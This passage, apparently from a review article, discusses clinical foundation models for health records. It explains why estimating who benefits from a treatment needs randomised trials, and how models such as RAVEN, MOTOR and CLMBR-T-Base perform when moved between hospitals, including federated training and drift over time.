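The model seems to have identified the patients whom the drug helps. The relevant score is the nine-point difference between the two observed benefits. Nobody can calculate an ordinary AUROC for benefit, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and her outcome under the alternative is unknown.

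Even with 2,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the nine points runs from about 3 to 15. Measuring the difference in benefit between two halves of a trial takes roughly four times as many patients as measuring the overall benefit with the same precision. This is a practical reason teams test prognosis instead, and a reason to be suspicious when a study of a few hundred patients claims to have found who benefits.

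The trial must also have randomised the treatment in question. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) evaluates its model on 1,994 breast cancer patients in five groups. One group of 362 is labelled UNIRAD, the name of a French trial that randomised patients to the drug everolimus or a placebo. Patients in that trial had not been randomised to chemotherapy, so comparing those who had it with those who hadn't would be subject to the same confounding as in hospital records.

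Where no suitable trial data are available, researchers can emulate a published trial in health records and check whether they reproduce its result. For trastuzumab, they would apply the trial's entry rules, start follow-up when a patient meets them, assign her to a group by the treatment she starts at that point, and follow both groups in the same way. Starting follow-up this way removes immortal time. They would then adjust for differences between the groups and compare the estimated benefit with the trial's.

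A foundation model could help with the adjustment, since its embedding summarises much of what might have influenced the doctor's choice of treatment. This seems a more promising causal use of Apollo than inferring treatment benefit from its response scores. But an embedding trained to predict future events may drop details that mattered to that choice, so this method needs testing too.

Reproducing one trial's result wouldn't prove much, because a biased method that makes every drug look good would match any trial in which the drug worked. The set of trials should therefore include drugs that failed or did harm. Researchers can also look at outcomes that the drug can't plausibly affect. If a cholesterol drug seems to prevent car accidents, the treated patients were probably more cautious to begin with.

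Emulated trials usually test the average benefit. In the invented trial above, the drug lowers the death rate from 17.5% to 12%. A model could reproduce that 5.5-point difference and still be wrong about which half of the patients gets most of the benefit. Researchers can check individual estimates directly with simulated records, because they set each patient's benefit themselves. These tests show whether a method can work, but not whether a real hospital's records contain enough information for it.

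### Uses that need only a prognosis

Many decisions don't depend on whether the drug caused the outcome. Once the 58-year-old woman has started trastuzumab, her doctors have to decide how often to see her, so they want to know how people like her do on the drug. In a treated-only task, the model predicts this. If 10% of patients account for half of the relapses in the following year, a clinic with few scanning appointments can see those patients sooner. Apollo's 17 tasks on adverse events could similarly help clinics choose who needs closer heart monitoring. The clinic would still need calibrated risks and a sensible threshold, but not an estimate of what would have happened without the drug.

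Prognostic scores can also make randomised trials more efficient. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the number of patients needed to about

1 − R²

times the original number. With an R² of 0.2, a trial of 1,000 patients could achieve the same precision with about 800. The score doesn't need to be causal or even very accurate, because randomisation still protects the comparison. This is a good argument for the trial-design use that Tempus describes, and it asks much less of the model than finding the patients who benefit.

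Follow-up planning becomes a causal question again if the clinic uses a low predicted risk to reduce care. Suppose patients with a weak heart have a 2% risk of heart failure on trastuzumab because cardiologists examine them every few weeks. A model trained on their records would correctly predict a low risk. If the clinic then cancelled the examinations, the 2% estimate would no longer apply. It is safer to use the score to add appointments first, and to test any reduction in a trial.

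## Testing models outside the health system that trained them

Most of the scores so far, including Apollo's, come from tests on patients of the health system that supplied the training data. Other hospitals have different patients, codes and practices, and researchers use several kinds of experiment to find out how a model would perform there.

With f as the pretrained model and g as the head, such as a linear probe, that turns its output into a risk, the prediction for a record x is

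risk = g(f(x))

Either part can come from the original hospital or from the new one:

| Experiment | Pretrained model f | Head g | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Original hospital | Original hospital, or none | RAVEN, from NYU Langone to Stanford |
| Local head | Original hospital | New hospital | MOTOR, from Stanford to MIMIC-IV |
| Continued pretraining | Original hospital, with further training at the new one | New hospital | CLMBR-T-Base, from Stanford to Toronto |
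| Retraining | New hospital | New hospital | The six FoMoH models at Columbia and on MIMIC-IV |

Papers often call all four "generalisation", but they test different things. Only an unchanged model can help a hospital that has no patients with known outcomes. Fitting a local head requires labelled patients, and continued pretraining also requires many unlabelled records and a lot of computing.

Retraining a model on a second dataset tests whether its design works there, but not whether its trained weights transfer. MOTOR and CEHR-GPT ranked first and second for discrimination both at Columbia and on MIMIC-IV, so their designs seem to work at more than one site. But Jeanselme and colleagues pretrained every model afresh on each dataset, so the result doesn't show whether weights trained at Columbia would be useful in Boston, where the MIMIC-IV data were collected. The same limit applies to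 ORA and to the intensive-care model ICareFM in the comparison by Jing and colleagues, who trained at both sites. Gao and colleagues make this distinction in their own work, noting that they tested RAVEN's weights at Stanford but have not yet retrained it on another health system's records, so they can't say whether their findings about down-weighting repeated codes hold elsewhere.

A test isn't external just because the model was trained on many hospitals. Epic's Comet models learned from 310 health systems, but their test patients came from the same database. A stricter design leaves one hospital out of training and then tests the model on that hospital's patients.

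### Unchanged weights

Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN externally on the 2,212 patients in the test set of EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark. For each of six conditions, the model predicted whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis within a year of leaving hospital. The researchers gave it no labelled examples from Stanford and did not update its weights.

RAVEN also received only about 25% of the rows in the data. Most of the lost rows were vital signs, which had no tokens in RAVEN's vocabulary. The team could translate 6,211 of 11,598 diagnosis codes and 3,743 of 5,433 drug codes. This mapping kept 92% of the drug entries but only 29% of the diagnosis entries, so the missing diagnosis codes must have been more common, on average, than the ones that were translated.

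The next table compares RAVEN with the best of four models that had Stanford's full training set:

| Disease | RAVEN's AUROC, best of three versions | 95% confidence interval | Best local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.705 | 0.653–0.757 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.661–0.872 | 0.793 |
| Heart attack | 0.686 | 0.635–0.734 | 0.741 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.523–0.777 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.694–0.865 | 0.885 |

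The best local model did better than RAVEN on all of these and on high cholesterol, the sixth disease. RAVEN came fairly close on hypertension and lupus, considering how much of the record it was missing. It did better than all four local models when they had few labels, up to 128 labelled patients per class for hypertension and up to 32 for pancreatic cancer.

The test includes only 20 patients who developed lupus and 21 who developed coeliac disease, too few to say much about the rarer diseases. The RAVEN column also slightly overstates performance, because it reports the best of three versions for each disease. The versions differ in how strongly they down-weight repeated codes. For coeliac disease, the column shows 0.672, but the version that the team uses for its main results scored 0.572. A hospital without labelled patients could not tell in advance which version would work best.

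Delphi-2M's developers trained the model, which covers more than 1,000 diseases, on volunteers in the UK Biobank. They then applied the same weights to Danish national records, where its AUROCs were somewhat lower. This test is harder than RAVEN's in one respect, because people who volunteer for a research cohort tend to be healthier than the population of a whole country. It is also easier in one respect, because Delphi-2M works mainly with broad ICD-10 diagnosis categories, which both countries record, so far less information is lost when the model is applied to the other country's data. However, this means the model can't use laboratory results or drugs.

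PRISM did less well when Shafiq and colleagues moved it unchanged from MIMIC-IV to MC-MED, another set of emergency-department records. Its AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.823 for gradient boosting trained on MC-MED. Fine-tuning on local patients raised PRISM's AUROC to 0.861. A hospital that tested only the unchanged model would therefore have chosen gradient boosting, even if it had enough labelled patients to fine-tune PRISM and get better results.

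### How the mix of patients moves the AUROC

The AUROC of RAVEN's main version for heart attack fell from 0.793 at NYU Langone to 0.686 at Stanford, while its AUROC for pancreatic cancer rose from 0.693 to 0.784. These opposite changes probably reflect differences between the two test sets rather than a change in the model's ability to predict each disease.

The two tests differ in their tasks and patients as well as their hospitals. The NYU test leaves out diagnoses in the first year after prediction, while the Stanford test covers only that year, when many pancreatic cancers already cause symptoms. The Stanford predictions also start at the end of a hospital stay, so the controls include few healthy young people. Patients over 60 make up 53% of EHRSHOT but 25% of the NYU patients with a recorded age.

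Age alone can move the AUROC a long way. Suppose a disease depends only on age, and a model predicts everyone's risk exactly right at two hospitals:

| Age group | True and predicted risk | Patients at a general hospital | Patients at a hospital for older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.1% | 4,000 | 0 |
| Middle-aged | 1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Old | 10% | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The model's AUROC is 0.83 at the general hospital but only 0.55 at the hospital for older people, because most patients there have the same risk and can't be ranked by it. Every predicted risk is correct, but someone who knew only the two scores would probably conclude that the model had failed to generalise.

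A higher score can hide a real failure in the same way. Suppose a team develops the model at the hospital for older people and moves it to the general hospital, where it now gives middle-aged and old patients the same risk. Its AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.70, even though the model has lost most of what it could do.

One check is to calculate the AUROC that the new hospital's mix of patients would produce if all the predicted risks were right. Each patient counts partly as a case, with weight p, and partly as a control, with weight 1 − p:

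expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × [1 if pᵢ > pⱼ, ½ if equal] / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of different patients i and j. For the hospital for older people, the formula gives an expected AUROC of 0.55. If the observed AUROC is also 0.55, the mix of patients explains the fall from 0.83. If it is 0.50, something else has lowered it too. The formula needs calibrated risks, so it wouldn't work with RAVEN's original scores.

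A simpler check is to compare two models on the same test patients, one trained at the patients' own health system and the other trained elsewhere, with nothing else changed. The difference between their results shows how much performance is lost by using the outside model.

Differences in prevalence can leave the ranking intact but make every predicted risk too high or too low. If patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the correction multiplies the odds:

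new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A disease that is less common at the new hospital is often also milder there, or doctors look for it less, and then this correction isn't enough.

A model's C-index can be higher at a hospital with worse records if follow-up there is shorter, because this leaves out late events, which tend to be harder to predict.

### Stanford's weights with a local head

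FoMoH includes one test of an outside model, a Mamba model that Stanford researchers had pretrained. The test kept the model's weights fixed and fitted a logistic regression to its output on Columbia's patients. The weights were not fine-tuned locally, as FoMoH says, but the logistic regression was fitted on up to 100,000 labelled Columbia records.

It still did badly, with an average discrimination rank of 7.64 out of eight in the first version of FoMoH. With 14 tasks and no ties, that average means it finished last on at least nine of them. In the newest version, Jeanselme and colleagues report that it consistently did worse than both the best count-based model and a Mamba model pretrained at Columbia.

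The external model and the local Mamba share a design, a type of head and a set of test patients, so neither the mix of patients nor a weakness of the Mamba architecture can explain the gap between them. The loss has to come from differences between the two hospitals' records, including how many of Columbia's codes the external model could use. Pang and colleagues found little overlap between those codes and the model's vocabulary, and a locally trained head can't recover information from codes the model never received.

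The rhythm of the records also differs:

| Average per patient and year | Columbia | Stanford (EHRSHOT) |
|---|---|---|
| Days with any entry | 118.4 | 28.6 |
| Diagnoses | 98.9 | 57.4 |
| Drugs | 84.3 | 133.2 |
| Procedures | 45.8 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory tests | 817 | 1,718 |

Jeanselme and colleagues write that Stanford's data are denser for every type of record, but by their averages Columbia has more diagnoses. The sites differ more in how many entries fall on the same day. Dividing one average by another gives about 7 laboratory tests per day with entries at Columbia and about 60 at Stanford. This Mamba model receives no dates, so it can infer elapsed time only from the sequence of events. A run of 60 tests would span a single day at Stanford but almost four weeks at Columbia.

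These figures are rough, since a few very ill patients can dominate an average. The Stanford column also covers the 6,739 patients in EHRSHOT, which excludes anyone with fewer than ten events, rather than the much larger group the model was trained on. FoMoH tested only one model at one new hospital, and a model that encodes time might have performed better.

MOTOR does encode time, and it fared better on MIMIC-IV. Steinberg and colleagues pretrained it at Stanford, fitted a linear probe for each disease on MIMIC-IV, and compared it with survival models trained from scratch there. They also tested it on the most recent nine months of Stanford's own data. Each cell in the table gives the time-dependent C-index of the best conventional survival model, followed by MOTOR's:

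| Disease | Stanford, main test | Stanford, latest nine months | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | 0.729 / 0.802 | 0.682 / 0.792 | 0.625 / 0.628 |
| Heart attack | 0.836 / 0.887 | 0.776 / 0.843 | 0.820 / 0.850 |
| Lupus | 0.807 / 0.863 | 0.810 / 0.880 | 0.807 / 0.819 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.805 / 0.864 | 0.750 / 0.809 | 0.736 / 0.802 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.824 / 0.865 | 0.786 / 0.870 | 0.748 / 0.828 |
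| Stroke | 0.840 / 0.875 | 0.768 / 0.836 | 0.780 / 0.812 |
| Average | 0.807 / 0.859 | 0.762 / 0.838 | 0.753 / 0.790 |

MOTOR's average score was 0.069 lower on MIMIC-IV than at Stanford. Conventional models trained on MIMIC-IV itself also scored 0.054 lower than their counterparts at Stanford, so most of MOTOR's drop seems to come from harder tasks or sparser records. The change in MOTOR's lead over the conventional models better measures the loss from the transfer. That lead shrank from 0.052 to 0.037 on average and almost disappeared for coeliac disease.

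The MIMIC-IV column gives the best MOTOR version for each disease, so the leading version may not always be the transferred probe. MOTOR's result on MIMIC-IV is still much better than the Mamba's at Columbia. The two studies differ in the model, the hospital, the tasks and the strength of the baselines, and the evidence doesn't show which difference matters most.

### Continued pretraining

Guo, Fries and colleagues had already pointed to a remedy in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024). They tested Stanford's CLMBR-T-Base on eight prediction tasks, using data from SickKids in Toronto and MIMIC-IV, and at first trained only a new head on the local data. The model matched gradient boosting trained on all of the local data, and did 13% better when only a few labelled patients were available.

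The team then continued pretraining the model to predict the next event, using the new hospital's records and starting from the Stanford weights instead of random ones. After that, the model needed fewer than 1% of the labelled training examples to match gradient boosting trained on all of them. It also needed 60 to 90% fewer patients to reach the same score as a foundation model trained from scratch at the same hospital.

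This is probably the strongest argument for sharing weights between hospitals, and it doesn't depend on the model working well on arrival. Guo and colleagues do name one risk, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that keeps training on new data can lose what it learned from the old. A hospital may not need what the model learned about how Stanford orders blood tests, but it would need what the model learned about a rare disease if its own records contain only three cases.

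The result also comes from a comparison with gradient boosting as it stood in 2024, which tied when labels were plentiful. Fine-tuning, as in the PRISM example, uses labelled outcomes instead, so it helps predict those outcomes but not necessarily others.

### Three intensive-care systems

Most transfer studies test one model in one direction. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested transfer in every direction between three American health systems: the University of Chicago (22,000 patients), Northwestern Medicine (65,756) and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the source of MIMIC-IV (34,495). Domain experts had already mapped all three datasets to the Common Longitudinal ICU Format, which solved much of the coding problem before the experiment started.

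The team pretrained next-event models with 77 million parameters on the first hospital stay of each patient. The models then had to predict 12 events, such as death or the need for a ventilator, from the first 24 hours of the stay. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three hospitals, with the longer-trained version of the event model:

| Model | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at another hospital | Trained on all three |
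|---|---|---|---|
| Next-event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |

When the models were moved to another hospital, the event model's performance fell by 0.025 and the boosted trees' by 0.079. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that generative pretraining makes representations much more portable. That may well be right, but the two losses might not be comparable. The event model needs a regression on top, and it is unclear from the description of the method whether the team fitted that regression at the original hospital or the new one. If they fitted it at the new one, the event model had local labels, while the boosted trees were moved unchanged.

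In that case, the fair comparison is with boosted trees trained at the new hospital, since anyone who has the labels to fit a regression can also use them to train trees. The trees had a higher AUROC than the transferred event model in five of the six transfers, with a slightly higher average (0.793 versus 0.785), and a higher AUPRC in all six.

Pooling the records of all three hospitals improved the event model by only 0.006 over local training, even though the data for the Chicago model grew more than fivefold. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that a shared format doesn't remove differences in patients, treatment, workflow and how often staff take measurements, so records from other hospitals may be redundant or even conflicting.

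Hospitals often can't pool their records for legal reasons, and federated training is a way around this. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for the next round:

new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × weights from hospital k

If each hospital's copy of the model were weighted by that hospital's share of all patients, Northwestern's copy would count for 54%, Boston's for 28% and Chicago's for 18%.

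After ten rounds, simple averaging of the weights gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.024 lower than that of an event model trained for the same time on pooled records. The loss was smallest at Northwestern, as one would expect if the largest hospital has the most influence on the averaged model. More rounds helped only slightly. The average AUROC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with ten, and was no higher with 50. FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining the weights, lowered the AUROC by 0.13 or more at every hospital.

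Federated training nearly matches pooled training, but pooling gave these hospitals little benefit over training on their own data. The best federated version differed from models trained for the same time on each hospital's own complete data by +0.001 in Chicago, −0.002 at Northwestern and −0.008 in Boston.

A hospital with little data has more to gain from a model trained elsewhere. The team shrank each hospital's training set and compared the resulting local model with the federated model from the earlier leave-one-out test, which was trained at the other two hospitals. The federated model was generally better when the local training sets were smallest. Local models became competitive once they had about 3,000 patients to train on.

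That number is an average over 12 outcomes, so applying it to each one would be risky. Death occurred in 8% of stays, so 3,000 patients include about 240 deaths. Severely low sodium appeared after the first day in only 0.2% of stays, or about six cases. A hospital could have enough patients to train its own mortality model and still do better with a model trained elsewhere for sodium.

### Change within one hospital

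A model can also become outdated within the health system that trained it. A drug approved after pretraining has no token in a fixed vocabulary. A more sensitive blood test detects heart attacks that doctors used to miss, and a new billing rule changes which diagnoses staff record.

On the latest nine months of Stanford data, the average C-index of the conventional survival models was 0.045 lower than in the main test, while MOTOR's was 0.021 lower. The results support Steinberg and colleagues' description of MOTOR as more robust to change over time, since its lead grew for five of the six diseases and stayed the same for fatty liver disease. Pretraining on years of records may teach a model several ways of recognising the same illness, so it depends less on any one code.

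It is less clear that the falls in score are due to the model ageing. A nine-month sample leaves little time for outcomes to appear, so events in the recent test probably come sooner after the prediction than those in the main test. MOTOR's scores for lupus and pancreatic cancer also went up, which ageing can't explain.

Many benchmarks divide patients at random, so they can't show whether a model performs worse in later years. Burkhart and colleagues trained on earlier admissions and tested on later ones in Chicago and at Northwestern. They had to divide patients at random in MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, because it shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy. Their locally trained event model scored highest there, at 0.821, compared with 0.801 and 0.809 at the other two sites. Some of that difference may exist only because the Boston model wasn't tested on later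 years than those in its training data.

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, they can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of heart failure, and treatment then prevents a third of the cases. Because 20 patients develop heart failure instead of 30, the model seems to overestimate risk by half. If the hospital recalibrated it to 20% and doctors stopped treating patients at that level, 30 of every 100 similar patients would again develop heart failure.

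### Where researchers have tested, and what a hospital needs to know

A 2026 systematic review of 53 studies found that 79% of the datasets came from the United States. Apart from those involving Denmark and Toronto, the transfers described here are also between large American teaching hospitals. MIMIC-IV is the new site for MOTOR, CLMBR-T-Base and the three-hospital study. Its data come from one hospital in Boston, so three good results on it shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

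Health systems differ more when a model is moved between countries. Nicora and colleagues point out that a foundation model reflects the diseases, guidelines and treatment pathways of the health system that trained it. They used a Stanford model in Pavia to predict how long patients stay in hospital. Length of stay depends partly on how ill a patient is and partly on when the hospital usually sends people home. A prediction head trained on local data can learn the second part fairly easily, because it is much the same for every patient, but it can't do much if an Italian patient's drugs are missing from the model's input.

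Given how much the results vary, one can argue that researchers should ask whether a model works on a particular hospital's patients this year, instead of whether it generalises. The hospital needs to know this and can't learn it from an average over other hospitals. Universal generalisation is also hardly relevant to a model with a local head, since every hospital ends up with a slightly different model. Burkhart and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should judge multi-site training by its benefit at a particular hospital.

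Testing a model locally seems the right way to decide whether to use it. A hospital can run the model on last year's patients, without showing anyone the predictions, and compare it with boosted trees trained on the same records. The results reflect the local mix of patients, codes and follow-up, so the hospital doesn't have to separate their effects. It would have to repeat the test, because passing once is weak evidence of how the model will perform three years later.

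But many hospitals have too few cases to validate a model locally. With 20 cases of lupus, RAVEN's AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.66 (mediocre) to 0.87 (very good). Halving that range would take about four times as many cases, and a small hospital might wait decades to see 80 cases of lupus. Small hospitals would also gain the most from a model trained elsewhere. They have to rely on results from other places, preferably several that resemble them.

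Testing a model only at the hospital whose data trained it also rewards the model for repeating that hospital's missed diagnoses. Testing it at a hospital where doctors look for the disease more carefully could expose these errors. For this purpose, evaluators should choose the outside hospital for the quality of its diagnoses rather than for easy access to its data, which is why MIMIC-IV and EHRSHOT are used.
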